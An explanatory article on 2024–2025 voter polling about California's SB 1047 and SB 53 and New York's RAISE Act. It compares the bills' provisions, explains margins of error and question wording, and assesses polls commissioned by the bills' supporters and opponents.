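# Voter polling on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025

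## The three bills and how to read a poll about a bill

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on the safety of the most capable general-purpose AI models. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train these models, and use computing power, cost or revenue to define what is covered. Both laws require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December. By October 2026 Illinois had a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

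Before SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a broader California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, and signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year later. Groups on both sides of SB 1047 paid for polls about it, and pollsters kept asking voters about AI safety bills through 2025. Those polls are the main evidence on whether a bill built around disclosure meets less resistance than one that also requires safeguards and exposes companies to lawsuits, particularly among Republicans and people close to the tech industry. Interpreting them requires some knowledge of what the bills contained, because a poll question may describe a bill inaccurately or only in part.

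### What each bill required

The version of SB 1047 sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), regulated the development process itself. Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build a means of shutting it down, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm" (such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure), keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve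 changes to the definition of covered models. The state Attorney General could sue for damages, including punitive damages.

SB 53 dropped most of this. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the new law. In the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the central duty is for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. With each new model, these developers must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments. Most of these are transparency requirements, meaning duties to publish or report something rather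 than to test, add safeguards or pay for harm. The law does go beyond transparency by protecting employees who report dangers and requiring developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Developers write these frameworks themselves, but a promise to test becomes binding once made.

The final wording of SB 53 came late. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the transparency act among the Assembly's amendments of 5 September 2025, just over three weeks before the signing. It also lists the organisations behind the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8.

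The table compares these two bills with the RAISE Act, which has two columns because its contents changed so much after the legislature passed it.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes, before training | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes |
| Publication | Redacted plan and audit report | Plan, and a report with each new model | Redacted plan | As SB 53 |
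| Testing | Required, with repeatable records | No set tests; developer publishes its method and a summary of results | Plan must set out tests; repeatable records | As SB 53 |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care to add them | Whatever the developer's own plan contains | "Appropriate" safeguards | As SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
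| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New agency | Board of Frontier Models | None | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Liability for harm | Attorney General could seek damages | No damages | No damages | No damages |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
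| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties start at $500 million revenue | Over $100 million spent on compute for such models | As SB 53 |

The figure 10²⁶ is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The SB 53 penalty comes from BillTrack50. SB 1047's percentages work out to larger penalties. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the smallest the bill would normally cover, they come to $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property loss or an imminent threat to public safety.

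### The RAISE Act in May, June and December 2025

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025. His first version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047 more than the later SB 53. It included a published safety protocol, mandatory safeguards, a release ban, yearly independent audits and whistleblower protections. Penalties could reach 5 per cent of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15 per cent for later violations.

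The main poll on the bill ran from 15 to 20 May 2025, and the bill's text changed during those days. Open States' *A 6453* dates a revised version, print A, to 16 May. The companion print from the New York State Senate replaced the percentage penalties with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million but kept the audits, the whistleblower section and the release ban. The two versions would have sounded nearly the same to a voter hearing a short description.

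Print B appeared in the Assembly on 9 June. The text that the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dropped both the audits and the whistleblower section. It also made it harder to attribute a harm to the developer when another person had committed it. The May text required only that the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely, while the June text required that they be a "substantial factor" and that the other person's conduct be a foreseeable, probable consequence of them. The June text still banned developers from releasing any model whose release would carry an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it.

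Hochul then held the bill until December. New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill, called chapter amendments, with the legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and said she had an agreement to clarify it. The text she signed on 19 December was still the June bill, including the release ban. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the enacted statute still used the old compute-cost thresholds. Lawmakers introduced the agreed changes in a separate bill on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Pozza, Scott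 and White.

That second bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the June text and replaces it with one modeled largely on SB 53. It removes the release ban and the free-standing duty to implement safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that it also drops the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" tests. Coverage now depends on company revenue instead of money spent on computing, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) had already noted that the two measures could cover different companies.

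New York's law differs from California's in several ways. A developer must report incidents within 72 hours and describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, while SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. To operate in the state, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay its running costs. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers can already register, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

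The May 2025 poll is therefore limited evidence of how voters view the present law. The bill then before the legislature included audits, whistleblower protections, mandatory safeguards and a release ban, none of which are in the law that takes effect in January 2027.

### Who the respondents are

Pollsters who ask about state bills usually interview registered voters or likely voters. Likely voters are registered voters whom the pollster expects to vote, based on their voting history or stated plans, and each firm sets its own criteria. They tend to be older and better educated than registered voters as a whole. A difference between a 2024 poll of likely voters and a 2025 poll of registered voters may therefore reflect the different groups polled as much as different opinions of the bill.

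A poll's results also depend on how the pollster finds respondents. In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Many cheaper surveys instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster then weights the answers. If people without a degree make up half the electorate but only 40 per cent of the sample, each of them counts as 1.25 people. Weighting corrects imbalances only in traits the pollster measures, such as age, sex, race, education and party. People who regularly answer online surveys may also be more at ease with technology than the general population, which could skew a poll about AI if the pollster doesn't measure that trait.

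### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample misses the true figure by a little, through the luck of who happened to be in it. The margin of error puts a size on that luck. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* )

If a poll were repeated many times with new samples, about 95 in 100 results would fall within the margin of error of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, and pollsters normally quote this widest value for the whole survey. In percentage points, it is about 98 ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of respondents, which gives ±3.1 for 1,000 respondents and ±3.5 for 784.

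The quoted margin of error applies to the topline, the result for all respondents. A crosstab breaks that result down by party, occupation or some other trait, and the margins are wider because each group has fewer respondents. In a poll of 800 voters that includes 400 Democrats, 200 Republicans and 80 technology workers, the margins are about ±4.9 percentage points for the Democrats, ±6.9 for the Republicans and ±11 for the technology workers.

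Comparing two polls widens the margin again, because both figures have sampling error. For two separate samples with margins *a* and *b*, the margin on the difference is √(*a*² + *b*²). Two polls at ±3.5 points each give √(12.25 + 12.25), or about ±5 points. If two such polls found support four points higher for one bill than for another, sampling error alone could explain the difference.

The same rule applies to the party gap, which is support among Democrats minus support among Republicans. In the imaginary poll above, the party gap has a margin of about ±8.5 points, and the difference between the party gaps of two such polls has a margin of ±12. A narrower bill could therefore win over many Republicans without the change showing up clearly in two ordinary state polls. Net support, the share in favour minus the share against, also has a wider margin than the quoted one, up to twice as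 wide.

These margins are best cases. Uneven weights reduce the information in a sample, so 784 interviews may tell us only as much as about 600 equally weighted ones, with a margin nearer ±4 points. The formula has no strict justification for opt-in panels, because nobody knows each person's chance of selection. Firms that report a margin for these panels anyway are assuming that their weights make the panel behave like a random sample. No margin of error accounts for the effect of question wording.

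### What a question about an unfamiliar bill measures

Wording matters more in polls about these bills than in most political polling. Voters usually already have a view on abortion or a sitting governor, but few could have named a provision of SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. Pollsters therefore have to describe the bill first, and the answer is mostly a reaction to that description. It shows whether people like the idea as they heard it, but it is weak evidence of a settled opinion that would survive a campaign against the bill.

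Accurate descriptions of the same bill can also lead respondents to different answers. A pollster could truthfully have told New Yorkers in June 2025 that the RAISE Act required the largest AI companies to publish safety plans, or that it let the state seek $30 million from a company over a repeat violation. The two descriptions would probably produce different results. A leading question pushes respondents towards one answer, for example by listing the disasters a bill would prevent and none of its possible drawbacks. Balanced wording gives arguments from supporters and opponents before asking for a view. This is better, but someone still has to choose the arguments, and a sponsor who writes both sides may give the opponents a weak one. Earlier questions in the same survey can also influence the answer, and leaving out a "not sure" option leads people with no opinion to pick a side.

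All three bills required large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, so a question that mentions only those two duties describes SB 1047 as well as it describes SB 53. Similar support for both on such a question would not show whether voters prefer the narrower design. A question that mentions mandatory safeguards fits SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act but overstates what SB 53 and the current New York law require. To learn whether dropping liability or the release ban changes support, a pollster would have to include those provisions in the question, ideally in a split sample, where a random half of respondents hears the broad bill and the other half hears the narrow one. With 800 respondents, this test could detect a difference of about seven points overall. Among 200 Republicans, 100 in each half, the difference would have to be about 14 points.

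## Polls on SB 1047 by its supporters in 2024

Most public polling on SB 1047 came from organisations that supported it. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, commissioned a survey of Californians in May 2024, according to The American Prospect. Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group, paid for a national survey in September. Both groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they promoted it together with the legislator who wrote it. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran three more polls of Californians in July and August.

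Support in these five polls ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. The lowest figure came from a question that included the opponents' arguments, and the two highest came from questions that left them out.

### A sponsor's poll of California voters in May

The May survey, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), covered 800 people likely to vote that November. Interviews ran from 18 to 22 May, and the State Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 during that period. The firm chose people from the voter file, a list of registered voters with their voting history, and interviewed them by phone or online in English or Spanish. This method is sounder than an opt-in panel because the pollster decided whom to approach. The stated margin of error was ±3.5 points.

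The question described a proposal without naming SB 1047. Under the proposal, California companies developing the next generation of the most powerful AI systems would have to test them for safety risks before release. A company whose tests revealed a risk of catastrophe would have to add reasonable safeguards. The question's examples were biological weapons, a power grid failure and turmoil in the financial system. The state's Attorney General could hold companies accountable if they failed to test or add safeguards. The main poll on the RAISE Act used very similar wording a year later.

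Seventy-seven per cent of respondents supported the proposal, and 55 per cent supported it strongly. Support was 82 per cent among Democrats and 73 per cent among both Republicans and independents. If the sample included about 400 Democrats and 200 Republicans, the nine-point gap between them would have a margin of error of about ±7 points, so the true gap could have been anywhere from about 2 to 16 points.

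The description fairly summarised the bill's central duties, but it left out the new state agency, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and the public computing centre that the bill would have set up. "Held accountable" is also a mild way to describe a lawsuit for damages. The larger problem is that the question was leading, since it mentioned three possible disasters and no possible drawbacks. The 77 per cent therefore measures how favourably people responded to the supporters' own summary when they had heard nothing from the other side.

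Later in the survey, David Binder Research gave respondents more information about the bill's core provisions and asked again. Support rose to 82 per cent, with gains of a few points in each party. The same people answered both times, so the rise shows the effect of the added information, which was chosen for a sponsor of the bill. The firm's summary does not include the text of that information or mention any counterarguments. On the second question, support was 82 per cent among white and African American voters, 83 per cent among Latino voters, and 87 per cent among Asian American and Pacific Islander voters.

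Two other results help explain the proposal's popularity. Among respondents, 66 per cent did not trust technology companies to focus adequately on safety, while 25 per cent did. When asked about priorities, 86 per cent said it was important for California to develop AI safety regulations, including 61 per cent who called it very important. These answers show a general wish for regulation and are consistent with support for either a narrow or a broad bill.

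### A sponsor's national poll in September

Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto SB 1047. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports the answers of 1,136 registered voters across the United States, whom YouGov surveyed through its online panel from 11 to 13 September. The stated margin of error of ±3.1 points accounts for weighting, which reduced the sample to the equivalent of about 1,000 equally weighted interviews.

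YouGov used the Binder description almost word for word. It added only that the legislature had recently passed the bill, and that the bill could have national effects because so many AI companies are in California. The results were also close to Binder's, with 78 per cent in favour, 12 per cent against and 10 per cent not sure. Support, combining "strongly" and "somewhat" answers, was 85 per cent among Democrats and 71 per cent among Republicans.

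The sample included about 540 Republicans after weighting, far more than an ordinary California poll would, so its party figures are relatively precise. The 14-point gap has a margin of error of about ±5 points. The two surveys' similar results suggest that Californians react to the description much as people elsewhere do. They are not evidence of what Californians thought of the bill in September, after months of argument in the state.

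Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) led with the result of a second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign the bill. Respondents had to choose between "sign it" and "reject it", with no "not sure" option. Eighty per cent chose signing and 20 per cent chose rejection. Support was two points higher than on the first question and opposition was eight points higher, so people without a firm opinion seem to have leaned towards rejection when they had to choose.

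That pattern was clearest among Republicans. Their support for signing was 71 per cent, the same as their support for the bill on the first question, while opposition rose from 17 to 29 per cent. Among Democrats, 90 per cent favoured signing. Removing the "not sure" option therefore widened the party gap from 14 to 19 points, even though the survey's description of the bill had not changed. A campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, reported the result as 80 per cent of Americans supporting the bill, without mentioning that the question had no "not sure" option or that the poll covered only registered voters.

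YouGov then told respondents that the bill would also create a publicly owned and operated cloud computing centre, giving companies of all sizes and academic researchers access to the technology needed to develop AI. With this addition, the share who wanted Newsom to sign fell to 72 per cent. Support fell five points among Democrats, to 85 per cent, and 12 points among Republicans, to 59 per cent. The share of Republicans who felt strongly that Newsom should sign fell from 43 to 29 per cent.

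The same people judged the bill before and after hearing about one more provision, so the result is useful evidence of how a bill's contents affect its support. It shows that Republicans can be sensitive to what is in an AI bill. But the added provision was a public computing service and placed no new duty on AI companies, so the result does not show that Republicans objected to the testing rules, safeguards or lawsuits that SB 53 later left out.

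In the same release, Economic Security Project Action cited another poll, in which 75 per cent of California's Latino voters supported SB 1047. The Latino Community Foundation (2024), which also backed the bill, ran that poll with BSP Research, interviewing 902 voters by phone and online. Two California charities, the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund and the California Community Foundation, paid for it. The survey was mostly about the November election, so there is less reason to suspect that it was designed to produce a particular result on AI. Eight in ten respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulation to keep AI safe, secure and trustworthy.

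### AIPI's July poll and the opponents' arguments

The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) polled 1,000 Californians through online panels on a single day, 9 July. The question named the bill and described it as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. It then gave arguments from both sides.

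Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and said California had to make sure developers took precautions as models became more powerful. Opponents said the bill would harm innovation, create red tape and drive companies out of the state. They also accused supporters of fearmongering and worried that small and open-source developers would suffer most.

Fifty-nine per cent supported the bill, 20 per cent opposed it and 22 per cent were not sure. Democrats supported it by 71 to 10 per cent, independents by 51 to 24 and Republicans by 44 to 33. Republican support was far below the 73 per cent in Binder's poll, and the gap between Democratic and Republican support was 27 points, three times as wide as in Binder's.

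The opponents' arguments are the most likely reason for the difference. Overall support was 18 points lower than in May, well beyond the comparison's sampling error of about ±6 points. Other differences may have contributed. AIPI used online panels instead of the voter file, gave the bill's number, and mentioned liability more directly. Binder also interviewed likely voters, who tend to be better educated, and in AIPI's results 63 per cent of graduates supported the bill, compared with 56 per cent of non-graduates. But even if Binder's sample had contained ten points more graduates, this would have added less than one point to overall support.

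AIPI had an interest in the result. Its stated mission is to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, and it says its role is to shape public opinion as well as measure it. In 2023 it had also worked on a poll with Encode Justice, which later became one of the bill's sponsors. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that backed SB 1047, published the July results in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), with a statement from its director calling the bill's measures "extremely popular".

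The question was nevertheless reasonably balanced. It gave the opponents three sentences and the supporters two, and put the opponents' case last. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the choice of arguments was debatable but that the AIPI wording was at least an attempt at balance. One could object that the fear-mongering charge attacked the bill's supporters instead of the bill, and took space from a stronger argument. The summary also made liability sound easy to avoid by describing it as applying only to developers who had failed to take appropriate precautions.

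The AI Policy Institute's bias is easier to see in its press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. The release reports overall support of 59 per cent and claims that support was "even higher" among Democrats, at 71 per cent, and independents, at 51 per cent, though 51 is lower than 59. It also leaves out the 44 per cent support among Republicans.

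Support was also weaker when AIPI asked what politicians should do. Fifty-two per cent thought Newsom should sign the bill if it passed, and 14 per cent favoured a veto. Only 47 per cent wanted their own representatives to vote for it, while 15 per cent wanted them to vote against it and 38 per cent were not sure. Forty-seven per cent said a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote.

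### Which provisions were popular

After the main question, AIPI asked separately about eight elements of the bill. The table shows the percentage who supported each one, with party results from the AI Policy Institute toplines and tech workers' results from the AI Policy Institute crosstabs. The last row shows the answers on the bill as a whole, for comparison.

| Provision, July 2024 | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap | Tech workers |
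|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures against hazardous capabilities | 74 | 83 | 66 | 66 | 17 | 71 |
| Cybersecurity, testing, safety protocols and risk management | 73 | 83 | 61 | 66 | 17 | 77 |
| Emergency shutdown capability | 73 | 79 | 67 | 70 | 9 | 70 |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 70 | 80 | 60 | 63 | 17 | 73 |
| Testing for catastrophic capabilities | 67 | 75 | 59 | 59 | 16 | 60 |
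| Cloud providers track who builds models and assess risks | 59 | 70 | 47 | 49 | 21 | 65 |
| Public cloud computing platform | 54 | 64 | 43 | 46 | 18 | 53 |
| New Frontier Model Division | 53 | 68 | 43 | 36 | 32 | 71 |
| Whole bill, with both sides' arguments | 59 | 71 | 51 | 44 | 27 | 64 |

The liability provision was among the most contested parts of SB 1047 in Sacramento, and SB 53 contains no equivalent. Yet 63 per cent of Republicans supported the provision and 12 per cent opposed it, a slightly better result than for testing. Republicans gave the least support to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office to oversee compliance, with 36 per cent in favour, 23 per cent opposed and 41 per cent not sure. These answers suggest that dropping the new agency would do more to win over Republicans than dropping liability.

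The answers are limited evidence because none of the eight items mentioned a drawback. "Hold developers of large models liable for catastrophic harms" is an easy principle to endorse, and respondents might have answered differently if the question had raised the possible effects on open-source software. Some items also overlap. Testing appears both on its own and in a bundle with cybersecurity and safety protocols, so the 73 per cent support for the bundle does not measure support for safety protocols alone, the element closest to what SB 53 requires.

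Republicans were also more opposed to the whole bill than to any single part. One in three opposed the bill, while 8 to 23 per cent opposed each provision. This may be partly because the main question placed the opponents' arguments directly before the answer. Some respondents may also have liked the individual rules but disliked the idea of a large package of state regulation.

An earlier AIPI poll found no party gap on testing. In AI Policy Institute's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, an October 2023 survey run with Encode Justice, 76 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted companies to test and certify powerful AI models. Nine months later, 75 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans supported SB 1047's testing rule. The wording had changed, and the 2024 respondents had just heard arguments against a specific bill. Either of these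 differences, or the intervening months of debate, could have made Republicans more cautious.

The AI Policy Institute's press release misreports some of the results on these provisions. It gives support for mandatory testing as 73 per cent among voters and 70 per cent among tech workers, but in the full results those figures are for the emergency shutdown item, and support for testing was 67 and 60 per cent respectively. The release also gives tech workers' support for liability as 60 per cent, when it was 73. These look like copying mistakes rather than an attempt to improve the results, because the second error understates tech workers' support for the bill.

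### Tech workers

In AIPI's July poll, tech workers supported SB 1047 by 64 to 17 per cent, and other respondents supported it by 58 to 20. Supporters emphasized this result because the industry's trade groups were among the bill's main opponents. In an August release on the Assembly vote, Scott Wiener's office claimed that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill.

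The sample is too small to support that claim. AIPI's stated margin for the full poll was ±5.2 points, against ±3.1 for a simple random sample of that size. The difference implies heavy weighting, and by the usual formula the 1,000 interviews gave only as much precision as about 355 equally weighted ones. If one respondent in ten worked in tech, the margin for that group would be about ±16 points, so the six-point difference between tech workers and everyone else could easily be chance. The 47-point lead among tech workers is too large to be chance, so the poll does support the conclusion that most tech workers on the panel favoured the bill as AIPI described it.

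In the AI Policy Institute crosstabs, 64 per cent of tech workers wanted Newsom to sign the bill if it passed, but only 46 per cent wanted their representatives to vote for it, even though the two questions were consecutive. Tech workers were more likely than other respondents to oppose testing, by 23 to 9 per cent, but also more likely to favour the new state agency, by 71 to 51 per cent. It is hard to find a consistent attitude behind these results, and some of the variation is probably noise.

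"Works in tech" is also a broad category. It could include a support technician or a salesperson at a software company, and only a small fraction of the people in it would work on frontier models or for a company that SB 1047 covered. The result is therefore weak evidence of AI developers' views.

### Too aggressive or not aggressive enough

Late in the July survey, AIPI asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive in regulating AI, just right or not aggressive enough. Fourteen per cent of respondents said it was too aggressive, 60 per cent just right and 25 per cent not aggressive enough. Among Republicans, the figures were 23, 53 and 23 per cent. Tech workers were more divided than other respondents. Nineteen per cent of them thought the bill too aggressive and 31 per cent not aggressive enough, compared with 13 and 25 per cent of people outside the industry.

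More Californians would probably have preferred lighter regulation than the 14 per cent who called the bill too aggressive. The results for this item show no "not sure" answers, although 22 per cent had been unsure whether they supported the bill at all. People without an opinion probably tended to choose the middle answer. Among Republicans, 33 per cent opposed the bill but only 23 per cent called it too aggressive, so some opponents must have picked one of the other two answers.

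### The rise in support during August

The AI Policy Institute's second survey, *Poll*, covered 1,000 California voters on 4 and 5 August and found 65 per cent in support and 25 per cent opposed. A third poll found 70 per cent support by the end of the month, according to The American Prospect. The three results suggest that public approval grew during the campaign over the bill.

The first part of that rise mostly reflects a drop in the number of undecided people. Between July and early August, support rose six points and opposition five, while the share without a view fell from 22 to about 10 per cent. Among people who took a side, 75 per cent supported the bill in July and 72 per cent in early August. The sampling error on the change in support is about ±7 points, so the increase could also be due to chance.

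Support for individual provisions also rose at the same time, from 74 to 83 per cent for safety measures, 73 to 83 for cybersecurity, 73 to 82 for emergency shutdown and 70 to 80 for liability. Californians are unlikely to have come to favour four separate rules more by nearly the same amount in under four weeks. A change in the mix of respondents, or in how the survey handled people who were unsure, would explain the pattern better.

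The increase from 59 per cent in July to 70 per cent in late August is too large for sampling error alone to explain. Changes in the bill are one possible explanation. According to Bustamante's note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Wiener amended SB 1047 on 15 August in response to industry advice, removing the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. The division had been the least popular provision in July, especially among Republicans, so removing it could have persuaded some people to support the bill.

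However, the late August question opened with the same description as the July one, which covered safety tests and liability but didn't mention the division. Respondents would have had to learn of its removal from the news. News coverage might also have moved opinion in other ways, since Elon Musk endorsed the bill in late August and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Given the unexplained shift between the first two polls, though, the series is not good evidence that public opinion changed or that softening the bill increased support.

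The party results moved even more than the toplines:

| Poll | Support | Oppose | Democrats in support | Republicans in support | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, California, May | 77% | Not published | 82% | 73% | 9 |
| AIPI, California, July | 59% | 20% | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| AIPI, California, early August | 65% | 25% | 72% | 57% | 15 |
| YouGov, United States, September | 78% | 12% | 85% | 71% | 14 |

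Between AIPI's first two polls, Republican support rose by 13 points and Democratic support by one, which cut the party gap from 27 points to 15. Wiener narrowed the bill in August, after both polls, so his amendments cannot explain the change. The 12-point change in the gap is within its margin of error, which is roughly ±17 points given the polls' sample sizes and weighting. Any comparison of party gaps in 2024 and 2025 has to allow for swings this large, since one occurred between two polls by the same organisation on the same bill.

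### Questions about narrowing the bill

The AI Policy Institute's early August survey is the most direct evidence from 2024 on whether voters wanted a weaker bill. Anthropic, an AI developer, had proposed amendments, and the institute asked about several changes that the company and other critics wanted. Twenty-three per cent agreed that SB 1047 went too far, might chill innovation and should be less strict, while 55 per cent agreed that it was good policy as it stood, because AI was becoming more powerful and called for a safety-first approach.

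Each answer included a reason, and "safety first" is an attractive one. Respondents had also heard about the bill only minutes earlier, so they had little basis for judging whether its details went too far. Still, more than twice as many people chose the stricter option, and the question did include the opponents' concern about innovation. Different wording would need to have a large effect to reverse that result.

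The more specific questions produced these results:

| Issue | Stricter option | Narrower option |
|---|---|---|
| When the law should apply | Enforce safety standards before any harm: 69% | Hold companies liable only after catastrophic harm: 17% |
| Whistleblower protection | Any safety concern, contractors included: 69% | Direct employees, and only violations of the company's safety policy: 17% |
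| Frontier Model Division | Keep it: 56% | Remove it: 16% |
| Published safety protocols | No redactions: 51% | Allow redactions: 25% |

Support for the stricter option was weakest on redaction, where the opposing argument is easiest to understand. A company might have good reasons to keep security details or trade secrets out of a public document. A quarter of respondents would allow redaction, as the final bill did.

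A preference for enforcement before harm is harder to relate to the later laws, because a voter who wanted the state to act early could reasonably have preferred either SB 1047 or SB 53. SB 1047's penalties applied only after harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer simply for failing to publish or follow its framework. The comparison on whistleblowers is simpler, since 69 per cent wanted broad protection and New York's law has none.

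AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, presented the August results as a public rejection of attempts to "water [the bill] down". Ten days after the survey ended, Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division, which 56 per cent had wanted to keep, and the next AIPI poll recorded the highest support of the three. Voters may have preferred the stricter options when AIPI offered them a choice, but there is no sign that removing one of those options reduced support for the bill.

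These polls did not persuade critics. The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned its own poll in August, and in September the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported a survey that the institute had written with a sceptic of the bill.

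## An opponents' poll and a jointly written poll on SB 1047

In late August 2024, just before the legislature's final votes on SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll in which 28 per cent of voters supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it. About two weeks later, AIPI polled Californians using questions it had written with a critic of the bill. In that poll, 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it.

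The two polls differed mainly in what respondents read before they answered. Both pollsters interviewed about 1,000 likely voters online, so they probably reached similar people. Sampling error could account for only about five points of the 34-point difference in support. Wiener's August amendments, made between the two polls, are not a good explanation either, because AIPI had already found 65 per cent support a few days before the Chamber's poll began.

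### The Chamber's question

The firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 people from 9 to 12 August. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, a memo by Adam Rosenblatt (2024), one of the firm's partners, gives the wording and results of five questions and a stated margin of error of ±3.1 points. The memo names no client, but the Chamber promoted the poll and later defended its wording.

Respondents were first asked about their views of AI. Eighty-seven per cent had heard "a lot" or "some" about it, and 33 per cent viewed it positively, compared with 26 per cent negatively. They then read that California had long led the world in innovation, and that experts expected AI to bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. California had about 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so 11 million more would have been an increase of about 60 per cent. The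 memo does not identify the experts. After reading this, 80 per cent said it was very or somewhat important for California to lead the AI industry.

In the next question, respondents read three claims about SB 1047. The first was that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The second was that small startups could be fined tens of millions of dollars for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The third was that some people said burdensome regulations like this one could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. The question then asked for respondents' views "given everything you just read".

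Twenty-one per cent strongly opposed the bill and 11 per cent strongly supported it. Twenty-six per cent chose "neutral", an option that may have drawn people with mild views on either side. Even among people who took a side, the two polls differed widely, with 38 per cent supporting the bill in the Chamber's poll and 71 per cent in the jointly written one.

The question did not mention safety, testing or catastrophic harm, so respondents who had not already heard of SB 1047 could not know what the bill was meant to prevent.

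### Comparing the claims with the bill

Bold Decision finished its interviews three days before Wiener amended the bill, so the fairest comparison is with the version of 3 July.

That version, the July text from the California Legislature, did create a new state body, a Frontier Model Division under a five-member board. The division would review developers' yearly certifications, publish anonymised incident reports, charge fees and issue guidance. These powers fell well short of determining how companies could develop AI, because developers only had to "consider" the guidance, and the division's main power to make binding rules concerned which models the law covered.

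By the time the Chamber promoted the poll, this claim was also out of date, because Wiener's amendments had removed the division, though they kept the board. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division's most important duties would pass to the existing Government Operations Agency.

The claim about small startups was the most misleading. The bill covered a new model only if its computing power cost more than $100 million, which according to The American Prospect was more than the estimated cost of any known model at the time. Only new legislation could change that threshold, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) described the idea that the bill directly covered startups, small businesses and academics as potentially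 the most widespread misrepresentation of it.

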